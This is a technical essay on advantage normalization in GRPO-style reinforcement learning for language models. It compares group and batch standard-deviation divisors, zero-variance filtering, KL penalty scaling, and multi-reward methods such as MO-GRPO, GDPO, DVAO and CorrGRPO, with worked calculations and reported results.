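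The most striking result comes from training on just 30 competition problems. GRPO solved 95% of them but none of the next year's problems on the first try, and it scored only 0.4% with 16 tries. REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the training problems, 2.5% of the new ones on the first try and 40% within 16 tries. On logic puzzles, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO averaged 55.7. But this version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch's mean as well as dividing by its standard deviation, so the divisor was not the only difference. With that baseline, a group of eight failures no longer has zero advantages.

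The version that keeps the group's mean scored 24.1 on math problems with Python tools, and GRPO scored 22.6. That version also estimated the penalty for drifting from the original model differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the divisor either.

*Part I*, which found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's, also tested using no divisor. The researchers trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 easy or hard problems, with eight answers per prompt. On easy problems, removing the batch's standard deviation made training more stable and improved accuracy. The rewards there had become nearly identical, so dividing by their small standard deviation had enlarged the updates. On hard problems, removing the divisor made little difference. A batch-wide divisor can therefore also become too small when almost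 every prompt in the batch has the same result.

In the largest comparison, a group divisor, a batch divisor and no divisor performed similarly. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with each option for about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They chose the batch divisor as marginally better, then tested their complete method by reversing one design choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most variants approached a similar final pass rate, and three repetitions of the complete method suggested an error margin of 0.02. Mistral's comparison for *Magistral* had also found no significant difference between the options.

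The divisor matters much more when the outcome depends partly on chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of uncertain events. Models trained with GRPO became extremely overconfident, while those trained with PPO or with GRPO without the divisor were well calibrated.

Suppose an event occurs 70% of the time, the model's forecasts are all close to 70%, and the reward is the negative squared error. A slightly higher forecast gains a little reward when the event happens and loses more than twice as much when it doesn't. Over many events the gains and losses cancel, which keeps the forecast at 70%. But if the code scores a whole group against the same outcome and then divides by the group's standard deviation, the gain and the loss become equal in size. The higher forecast is then rewarded 70% of the time and penalized by the same amount the other 30%,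 so the model drifts toward 100%.

### Filtering out zero-variance groups

Any algorithm that subtracts the group's mean gets no learning signal from a group with identical rewards, whatever the divisor. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and samples new prompts until the batch contains only mixed ones. This was mainly meant to address prompts that the model had mastered. As the number of all-correct groups grew, fewer prompts contributed to each update and the updates became noisier.

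The developers added five changes to GRPO one at a time while training a 32-billion-parameter model with 16 answers per prompt. The filter came last and produced the largest gain, raising the score on the 2024 AIME competition from 42 to 50. Because they added the changes in a fixed order, it is unclear how much the filter would have helped alone.

Filtering requires many extra samples when successes are rare. At a 2% pass rate, the code must generate about 54 programs for every group of eight that it keeps. Comparisons by number of updates don't count these extra samples. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains models to judge image quality, tested the filter on a task where only 16% of groups had zero variance. The filter required 1.87 times as many samples and 40% more training time, and improved the correlation with human ratings by less than 0.01. The researchers went back to GRPO. In *Comparative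 Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a run with the filter fell behind one without it after about 75 steps.

Khatri and colleagues reached a higher final pass rate when they dropped zero-variance groups than when they kept them. They did not replace the dropped groups, so the method needs no extra samples. Zero-variance groups add nothing to the gradient, but if kept, they still count in the average over the batch, so the size of the update depends on how many there are.

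The filter discards groups that GRPO would learn nothing from anyway. If the code replaces each one with a randomly chosen new prompt, as DAPO does, every prompt's average contribution grows by the same factor and the balance between prompts stays the same. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter discards most hard prompts and so concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, which is a fair description of the batches but not of a change in that balance. The paper proposes sampling more answers for harder prompts, which does change the balance.

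*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises another objection. It shows that on hard prompts, filtering out all-fail groups greatly increases the average size of a wrong answer's advantage but barely changes that of a correct one. At a 2% pass rate, a failing program has only a 13% chance of being in a group with a pass, so the filter makes the average failure's advantage 7.6 times as large. A passing program is almost always in a mixed group already. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen rather than to repeat the rare correct ones. But passes and failures have equal total weight in every mixed group, with or without the filter. The averages change because the filter removes failures that had zero advantage and so had no effect on the policy.

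Sampling the same prompt again until its results are mixed does favor hard prompts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one pass and one failure takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

samples, which is 3 at a pass rate of 50% and 50 at a pass rate of 2%. With groups of eight, repeating a 2% prompt until a mixed group appears makes its contribution to each update 6.7 times as large. Bay and Yearick's simulation resampled groups in this way. The hardest prompts improved faster than under GRPO or Dr. GRPO, at the cost of 3.5 times as many samples.

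### A penalty outside the division

GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The penalty is separate from the reward, so the code divides the reward by the group's standard deviation but not the penalty. If $D$ is the divergence on a prompt and $\beta$ the penalty's coefficient, the update with a large group is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\nabla_\theta D = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\sigma\,\nabla_\theta D\right)$$

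The expression in parentheses is the update for an ordinary reward with a penalty of strength $\beta\sigma$, so in reward units the penalty is weaker on prompts where rewards vary little. With $\beta = 0.04$, its strength is 0.02 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0056 at 2%. A model can therefore move further from its original behavior to gain one percentage point on a prompt with a 2% pass rate than on one with a 50% pass rate.

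Small groups reduce this difference too. Most groups for a hard prompt have zero variance. In those groups the reward has no effect but the penalty still applies in full, so the whole update pulls the model back toward its original behavior. Averaged over all groups of eight, the penalty's strength in reward units is 0.022 at a 50% pass rate and 0.016 at 2%.

The variation can be much larger with graded scores, because their standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. If one prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and another's 0.01, the penalty is 25 times as strong on the first. Changing the units of the whole reward has no effect. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies $\sigma$ by ten, so the penalty grows by the same factor. Without the division by $\sigma$, the penalty would stay the same and become weaker relative to the reward.

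With a batch-wide divisor, the penalty's strength is $\beta\sigma_{\text{batch}}$, which is the same for every prompt in a batch but can change between batches. The basic version of REINFORCE++ avoids this variation by subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalizing. The reward and penalty then share a divisor, so the strength stays at $\beta$. DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Khatri and colleagues' method leave out the penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary for reasoning models with rule-based checks, because its main purpose is to keep a policy within the range where a learned reward model is accurate.

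## What is lost when rewards are summed before group normalization?

Normalizing a single pass/fail reward within a group changes how much each prompt counts. With several rewards, normalization can also change how much each reward counts, because most training code adds the rewards first and normalizes only the totals. NVIDIA's project page *DLER GDPO* reproduces the relevant lines from TRL, an open-source training library. The code multiplies each reward by its coefficient, sums the results and applies GRPO's formula to the totals, with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

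Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of stream $k$ within the group, $\sigma_R$ that of the totals, and $z_{k,i}$ the advantage that answer $i$ would get if stream $k$ were the only reward. Ignoring the small constant, the algebra in *DVAO* implies that

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k (r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sigma_R} = \sum_k \frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\, z_{k,i}$$

The fraction in front of $z_{k,i}$ is the stream's actual coefficient in that group. In the programming example, a typical group with one passing program has $\sigma_R = 0.269$, which gives the tests a coefficient of 0.98 and the grader 0.17. In a group with no passing program, the tests have a coefficient of 0 and the grader has a coefficient of 1. The nominal values in both groups are 0.8 for the tests and 0.2 for the grader.

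### Different outcomes, same advantages

The simplest case has two answers and two pass/fail rewards with equal coefficients, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the totals differ by $d$. Each is $d/2$ away from the mean, and the standard deviation is $d/\sqrt 2$ if the code averages squared differences over one less than the number of answers, as TRL does. The advantages are

$$\pm\frac{d/2}{d/\sqrt 2} = \pm\frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx \pm 0.71$$

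whatever the value of $d$. Liu and colleagues, who described this collapse in *GDPO* in January 2026, list all six possible pairs of totals. The pairs (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2) all become (−0.71, 0.71), and the three ties become (0,0). Against an answer that earns nothing, an answer that earns both rewards therefore gets the same advantage as an answer that earns one. Liu and colleagues argue that it should get more. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give it twice as much, ±1 instead of ±0.5, and so would normalizing each reward separately, with ±1.41 instead of ±0.71.

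*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. In the programming example, a program that passes the tests has a blended reward of 0.92, which becomes 0.71 after normalization when the other program fails and has a reward of 0.10. A failing program that the grader scores at 0.51 also gets 0.71 when the other is scored at 0.50.

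Larger groups lose less. In a group of three, for example, totals of 0, 1 and 2 become −1, 0 and 1, which keeps the spacing between answers. Normalization still removes the difference in scale between groups.

Liu and colleagues plot the number of distinct advantage patterns as they add answers to a group or rewards to a blend. In both plots, separate normalization pulls further and further ahead of summing first, while dropping the standard deviation adds only a few patterns. For two pass/fail rewards with equal coefficients, a count by hand that ignores the order of the answers gives these numbers:

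| Answers in the group | Sum, then normalize | Sum, then subtract the mean only | Normalize each reward, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

More patterns do not necessarily mean more useful information. Suppose two answers in a group of four earn one reward each and the other two earn nothing, so the totals are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Separate normalization gives advantages of ±0.87 if both answers earned the same reward, but ±1 if they earned different ones. An engineer who set equal coefficients may have no reason to want that difference.

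Separate normalization also loses some distinctions. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three in which one reward is (1,1,0) and the other is (0,0,1). Every total is 1, so summing first produces no signal. Separate normalization with equal coefficients produces no signal either, although they write that separate normalization would. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the normalized values are opposites and add up to zero.

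Part of the collapse comes from adding the rewards, before any division. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that answers with the same weighted sum get the same advantage whatever their individual rewards, and that this holds for graded rewards as well as pass/fail ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of an accurate but verbose answer and a brief but wrong one. Whether this is a fault depends on what the coefficients mean. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the coefficients are meant to weight the raw rewards, summing first follows the intended target. Two answers with equal totals are then equally good by the engineer's own standard.

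### The reward that varies most

*MO-GRPO*, from September 2025, measures each reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For a very large group, the advantage is the total reward minus one constant and divided by another, so it has the same correlation with each reward as the total does:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + X_k}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_R}$$

Here the rewards already include their coefficients, and $X_k$ is the sum of reward $k$'s covariances with the others. If the rewards are uncorrelated, $X_k$ is zero and the correlation is $\sigma_k/\sigma_R$, whose square is the variance share. For the paper's example of two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, or variance shares of 4% and 96%. In the paper's translation experiments, such an imbalance led one model to stop writing in Japanese,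 the target language, which improved its readability score.

All answers in the group share the divisor, so the division does not cause this imbalance. Researchers who combined several learned reward models noticed the problem early. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, May 2025), a system for training image and video generators, normalized each reward separately because reward models often use different scales. A month later, *BNPO* (Xiao, Zhang and Cao, 2025) did the same for pass/fail rewards, to keep normalizing one reward from interfering with another.

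The reward with the widest spread also largely determines the divisor. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) expresses the variance of the total as the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances. In its example of four answers and three rewards, one reward's variance makes up 91% of that sum, so that reward's spread mostly determines how strongly the model learns from all three.

Negative covariances make the divisor smaller. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 1.41 when they are uncorrelated but 0.45 when their correlation is −0.9. When two rewards nearly cancel, the division therefore magnifies the remaining differences in the total.

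A second reward can even give a correct answer a negative advantage. *DRPO* (2025) describes a group of six answers, three of them correct, in which a length penalty reduces the correct answers' rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answers get 0. The group's average is 0.255, so the longest correct answer, with a reward of 0.2, has an advantage of −0.17. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever other rewards are added to a correctness check. Subtracting the mean causes the negative sign, so removing the division by the standard deviation would not change it.

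### How the dense coefficient cancels

The correlation formula in *MO-GRPO* assumes an infinitely large group. For the programming example it gives 0.91 for the tests and 0.41 for the grader, which suggests that the tests dominate. But in a group of eight, all the programs usually fail, and then the tests add nothing to the spread. If $s_i$ is the grader's score for program $i$ and $\sigma_s$ the scores' standard deviation, the advantage is

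$$A_i = \frac{w_2(s_i - \bar s)}{w_2\sigma_s + \varepsilon} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The coefficient $w_2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The grader's advantages have a standard deviation of 1 whether its coefficient is 0.2 or 0.002.

The constant $\varepsilon$ limits the cancellation only when the weighted spread $w_2\sigma_s$ is not much larger than $\varepsilon$. TRL sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, and the training framework in a study discussed below sets it to 0.000001. The table shows the standard deviation of the advantages in an all-fail group when the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25.

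| Grader's coefficient | Weighted spread | With ε = 0.0001 | With ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.00002 | 0.000005 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

Cutting the coefficient a hundredfold, from 0.2 to 0.002, reduces the grader's influence in these groups by only a sixth with the larger constant and has almost no effect with the smaller one. The constant also matters when the grader gives nearly identical scores. At a coefficient of 0.2, TRL's setting would halve the normalized spread of scores with a standard deviation of 0.0005.

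The same cancellation occurs when every answer is correct. *APR* (February 2026), a paper on shortening the reasoning of language models, gives each correct answer a reward of 1 minus a penalty for redundant length. If the whole group is correct, only the penalty varies, so normalization cancels almost all of the effect of its coefficient.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) derives the result for two wrong answers with a length penalty. Two unequal rewards always give the same pair of advantages, so a one-token gap between the answers counts as much as a thousand-token gap. The paper also concludes that the advantage grows without limit as the two lengths converge, but only the advantage per token of difference does.

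*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025), an earlier paper, treated the effect as a benefit. Its reward combines accuracy with the diversity of the answers. When accuracy is the same throughout a group, the diversity reward supplies the variance, so the model still learns from a group that would otherwise provide no training signal. This is an advantage if the dense reward deserves full weight whenever the sparse reward doesn't vary within a group, but an engineer who gave the dense reward a small coefficient as a tiebreaker presumably didn't want it to have that much weight.

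Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation on language-model agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted its next observation and received a dense reward equal to the change in its prediction score times a coefficient. These changes mostly cancel over an episode, so the dense reward could add at most its coefficient to the total.

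That limit on the total did not limit the advantages. The code treated every step as a separate sample and normalized up to 200 of them together, which allows advantages as large as 14. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between about 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend across the coefficients. All three agents ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. In the collapsed ALFWorld runs, the agents learned to predict their surroundings almost perfectly while failing the tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, agents did about as well as those trained without the dense reward.

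In the all-fail groups, the agents received the dense reward but also lost 0.1 for invalid actions. If the penalty had varied much more than the dense reward, the coefficient would again have made little difference, this time because the penalty outweighed the dense reward. A trend could appear only if the two varied by similar amounts. Agents trained with the penalty but without the dense reward did not collapse, which suggests that the dense reward caused the collapse.

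### From 83% to 14%

Before group normalization, the tests account for 83% of the variance in the programming example. To find their share afterward, we consider groups with different numbers of passing programs separately. If $k$ of the eight programs pass, the test results have a variance of $\frac{k}{8}(1-\frac{k}{8})$ within the group, and the coefficient of 0.8 multiplies this by 0.64. The grader's scores have an average variance of 0.0625 × 7/8 = 0.0547 within a group of eight, and the coefficient of 0.2 multiplies this by 0.04, giving 0.0022.

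With one passing program, the tests' weighted variance is 0.64 × 0.109 = 0.070, and their share is 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.0022), or 97%. This ignores chance correlations between test results and grader scores within a group. Multiplying each share by the frequency of its kind of group, and adding up the results, gives the average:

| Passing programs | Frequency | Tests' variance share | Contribution to the average |
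|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.08% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 13.89% | 97.0% | 13.47% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 98.2% | 0.97% |
| 3 or more | 0.04% | 98.6% | 0.04% |
| Average | | | 14.48% |

The tests' share therefore falls from about 83% to about 14%. The 83% is the tests' share of the variance summed over all groups. A group without a pass has only about 3% as much variance as a group with one pass, so it adds little to that sum. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives every group a variance of 1, so each of the many groups without a pass counts as much as each of the few with one. The division multiplies the grader's weighted scores by about 21 in a group without a pass and by 3.7 in a group with one. A single divisor for the whole batch, or no divisor, would leave the share at 83%.

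Adjusting the coefficients can hardly change this result. No matter how small the grader's coefficient is, the tests' average share cannot exceed 14.9%, the proportion of groups with at least one pass, unless the weighted spread is so small that $\varepsilon$ matters. Without group normalization, setting the grader's coefficient to 0.002 would raise the tests' share above 99.9%.

Larger groups help more, because more of them contain at least one pass. The tests' share would be 26% in groups of 16 and 62% in groups of 64. A higher pass rate also raises the share, to about 98% in groups of eight with a pass rate of 50%. The grader therefore has the most influence early in training, when it might train the model to write programs that look good but don't work.

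### When is the loss harmless?

When every reward in the sum is pass/fail, groups differ little in scale, as with a single pass/fail reward. With two such rewards, equal coefficients, and groups of eight in which the totals are not all equal, dividing by each group's standard deviation changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of about three at most.

The loss can also be harmless when only the ranking of answers to a prompt matters. If the rewards depend only on the answer, and the group is large enough for its standard deviation to match the true one for that prompt, then dividing by that standard deviation rescales the prompt's update without changing its direction. This affects only the balance between prompts.

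Noise makes the division more harmful. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that when answers barely differ in quality, most of the spread in a dense reward may be noise, which the division scales up to the size of a real difference in quality. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved both quality and diversity with a learned reward for open-ended writing, but made little difference with a sparse, noise-free reward. Adding a grader's score to test results combines a noisy reward with a noise-free one, and in groups where every answer gets the same test result, only the noisy reward varies.

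Small groups can reverse the preference even without noise in the grader. Suppose a model writes programs in two styles. Polished programs always fail the tests, and the grader gives them 0.6. Plain programs pass 10% of the time, and the grader gives them 0.5. The average blended reward is 0.12 for polished programs and 0.18 for plain ones, so the plain style is better under the engineer's coefficients.

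In a group with one program of each style, however, the plain program gets the higher reward only one time in ten. Its lead is then 0.78, while the polished program's lead in the other cases is only 0.02. The division turns both leads into the same advantages, so training favors the polished style. The same happens in groups of eight with four programs of each style. In 66% of those groups no program passes, and the polished programs get an advantage of 1 and the plain ones −1. Averaged over all groups of eight, the polished programs are ahead by about 1, whereas without the division the plain programs would be ahead by 0.06. Training can therefore favor the worse style even when the answers in each group are ranked correctly, if the better style succeeds only occasionally.

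## Does normalizing each reward separately restore the intended balance?

When training code adds the rewards and then normalizes the total, a grader's small coefficient can cancel out. The obvious remedy is to normalize each reward before adding them, as DanceGRPO did for image generators. MO-GRPO, from Japanese researchers including a team at CyberAgent, and Nvidia's GDPO turned this into a general method for training language models on several rewards.

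### The two algorithms

MO-GRPO computes the advantages for one prompt in four steps:

1. Sample a group of $G$ answers and score each with all $K$ rewards.
2. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation plus 0.0001.
3. Add up each answer's $K$ normalized rewards.
4. Use the sum as the advantage of every token in the answer.

The method has no coefficients, and multiplying a reward function by a positive one has no effect because step 2 cancels it. *MO-GRPO* presents this as a benefit because nobody has to tune the reward scales.

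GDPO shares the first two steps. If $z_{k,i}$ is the normalized value of reward $k$ for answer $i$, it then computes

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k z_{k,i}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}} + \varepsilon}$$

The coefficients are applied after the normalization, so they don't cancel within a group. The mean and standard deviation in the second formula cover all answers to all prompts in the batch. Every normalized reward averages zero in every group, so the batch mean is already zero and only the division has an effect. Liu and colleagues included this step to keep the advantages from growing with the number of rewards, since the sum of $K$ uncorrelated normalized rewards has a standard deviation of $\sqrt K$. Without this step, some of their runs failed to converge.

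*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that the batch step makes GDPO differ slightly from GRPO even with a single reward. Suppose the rewards vary within only $M$ of a batch's $B$ groups. The squared advantages average 1 in those groups and 0 in the others, so the standard deviation across the batch is $\sqrt{M/B}$. Dividing by it multiplies GRPO's advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$. If the tests were the only reward in the programming example, rewards would vary within about 15% of groups and the factor would be about 2.6. Adam mostly cancels a constant factor, but this one changes between batches. In a batch of 16 prompts, it would be 4 if rewards varied within one group and 2 if they varied within four.

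### From 14% to 70%

In the programming example, 14.9% of groups contain a passing program. In those groups, the tests' normalized values have an average square of 1, which the coefficient of 0.8 turns into 0.64. Over all groups, the tests therefore contribute 0.64 × 0.149 = 0.0955. The grader's scores vary in every group, so the grader contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The tests' share of the total squared advantage is

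$$\frac{0.0955}{0.0955 + 0.04} \approx 70\%$$

compared with 14% when the code adds the rewards first. GDPO's batch step divides everything by the same number and leaves this share unchanged.

The tests still contribute nothing to the 85% of groups without a pass. The improvement comes from the grader. Before the batch step, its advantages in those groups now have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1. The grader's coefficient also affects the balance again, and reducing it to 0.002 would raise the tests' share above 99.9%.

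With its equal coefficients, MO-GRPO would give the tests only 13%. The paper proves that $K$ uncorrelated rewards all have the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt K$. But the theorem assumes infinitely large groups, in which a sparse reward always varies.

The share returns to 83% if we add the raw rewards, subtract the group's mean and divide by one number for the whole batch. The table compares the three approaches at different pass rates, with groups of eight.

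| Pass rate | Add, then divide by the group's spread | Normalize each reward, then add | Add, then divide by the batch's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 20% | 34% |
| 2% | 14% | 70% | 83% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% | 98% |

Whether 70% is the right balance depends on what the engineer meant by 0.8 and 0.2. If the coefficients apply to the raw scores, the target is 83%. If the tests were supposed to vary four times as much as the grader, the target is 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%. Per-reward normalization reaches 94% in groups that contain a pass but falls short of both targets overall. At this pass rate, reaching 94% overall would require a coefficient ratio of about ten to one, which would fall as the model improved.

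### MO-GRPO's experiments

In the paper's 50-action bandit, MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO across five random seeds. Each of the three rewards is roughly the action's fixed underlying value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. One of the rewards also subtracts a tenth of the noisiest reward.

This setup suits per-reward normalization because all three rewards favor the same actions and the ones that vary least are the most accurate. If the policy starts by choosing at random, the differences in value are about a third of the noise in the plain sum but more than twice the noise in the normalized sum. The experiment therefore tests how well normalization filters noise more than how well it balances competing goals.

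In translation, the rewards for accuracy and readability conflict. The researchers used both to train three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate from English. For translations into Japanese, the readability scores vary about three times as much across texts as the accuracy scores. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each trained model's translations with those of the original model, considering both accuracy and readability. The table shows how often it chose the trained model's translations.

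| Target language | Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese | Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Japanese | Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese | Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese | Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

With GRPO, Llama's readability score in Japanese rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. The judge's preferences don't always match these scores. Qwen trained with MO-GRPO scored almost the same as the original model on both rewards, yet the judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time.

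When asked for Chinese, Llama answered in another language 14.7% of the time before training, 68.7% after GRPO, 70.7% after Dr. GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. The researchers then fixed the faulty reward by adding a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, which removed most of the difference between the methods. The wrong-language rate fell to 1.2% for GRPO and Dr. GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the judge's preference for GRPO rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

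For general instruction following, the researchers combined a learned reward model that tends to favor long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's score from the reward model from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, so training achieved very little. The paper still counts this as a success, arguing that a model should stay close to its starting point when two important rewards conflict.

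MO-GRPO kept its advantage over GRPO in groups of two, four and six answers. With GRPO, larger groups made the Japanese translations more readable but less accurate, while MO-GRPO's scores stayed nearly constant. In tests with larger models, GRPO lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 0.59 to 0.57, while MO-GRPO raised it to 0.62. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, readability and accuracy did not conflict, and the two methods performed similarly.

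The most informative ablation replaced each group's statistics with a fixed mean and standard deviation for each reward, measured in advance on older translation data. This worked almost as well, and readability did not dominate the other rewards. The researchers concluded that giving each reward a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. They still preferred MO-GRPO because fixed scales require an extra pass through the data and the right values differ between news, literature and social media.

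### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, scored the correctness of the calls, and another, 0 or 1, checked the format. They trained for 100 steps with four answers per prompt and averaged the results of five runs.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
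| 1.5 billion | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| 3 billion | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

The smaller model, when trained using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format, probably because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies the format reward in groups where correctness barely varies, so the same cancellation that makes a grader too influential can also help the model learn from a useful reward with a small range.

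For mathematics, the rewards were a correct answer and a length of at most 4,000 tokens. Three models trained for 500 steps with 16 answers per prompt. These are the results on AIME, the hardest of five benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
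| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

All the models lost accuracy as they learned to write shorter answers, but they lost less with GDPO than with GRPO. In the fifteen comparisons, covering five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. It had fewer overlong answers in all fifteen. With both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to meet the length limit within about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped at first. After about 400 steps, GRPO's accuracy began to fall again while GDPO's kept rising.

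GDPO did not make the coefficients reliable. When Liu and colleagues lowered the length reward's coefficient from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 in the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. Only a coefficient of 0.25 clearly weakened the length limit. They attribute the small changes to the length reward being much easier to earn, and propose giving it only for correct answers.

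The normalization may contribute. When 15 of 16 answers meet the limit, the remaining one gets a normalized length reward of $-\sqrt{15}$, or about −3.9. With a coefficient of 0.5 this is still about −1.9, while a wrong answer gets −1 from the correctness reward when half the group is correct. The length reward can therefore still penalize the last violations heavily when the model almost always meets the limit.

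In the programming experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 24,000 problems with two rewards, one for the proportion of tests passed and one for correct programs within the length limit. On all four benchmarks, the model passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests with GDPO than with GRPO, and about as many of its answers were too long. After Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the model passed about the same number of tests with either method. With GDPO, its answers exceeded the limit 2.7 to 4.1 points less often, and its programs had errors 0.7 to 2 points less often.

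### Later comparisons and rival methods

Other researchers found mixed results. *DVAO* compared four methods, each with two rewards, on mathematics with a length limit and on tool use. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task and model size | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add | GDPO | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 39.0% | 38.8% | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | 46.3% | 45.4% | 14.7% | 47.5% |
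| Tool use, 3 billion | 51.0% | 53.5% | 52.7% | 56.7% |
| Tool use, 7 billion | 58.4% | 44.3% | 60.1% | 63.0% |

In mathematics, GDPO left both models less accurate than before training, although they met the length limit almost perfectly. GDPO differs from the method in the column to its left only in the final batch step, which multiplies all advantages in a batch by one number. Adam should cancel most of that, so it is hard to see why the step would lower scores by 25 to 31 points in mathematics and raise them by 16 in tool use with the larger model. The table shows only one trained model per method, so some of these gaps may be due to differences between runs.

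DVAO also normalizes each reward separately, but then multiplies it by its own standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k z_{k,i}}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k (r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}$$

The standard deviations in the numerator cancel, leaving the weighted sum of raw rewards. The method that did best in the comparison therefore undoes the per-reward normalization within each group. It differs from summing the rewards before normalizing only in its divisor, which is the sum of the rewards' standard deviations rather than the standard deviation of their sum. When every program fails, the grader's coefficient cancels, as it does in GRPO.

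CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' method, also keeps the raw sum in the numerator. It divides this sum by the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards, including each varying reward's correlation of 1 with itself. The divisor is $\sqrt 2$ when two rewards vary and are uncorrelated, and 1 when only one of them varies. The divisor does not depend on the rewards' scales, so the grader's coefficient does not cancel.

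Hu and colleagues trained programming models with seven rewards, including separate checks that the code parses, compiles, runs and passes the tests. On average over four benchmarks, GDPO's pass rate was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With 7 billion parameters, GDPO reached 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%. CorrGRPO had the highest pass rate at every size, 0.8 to 2.6 points above the better of the other two.

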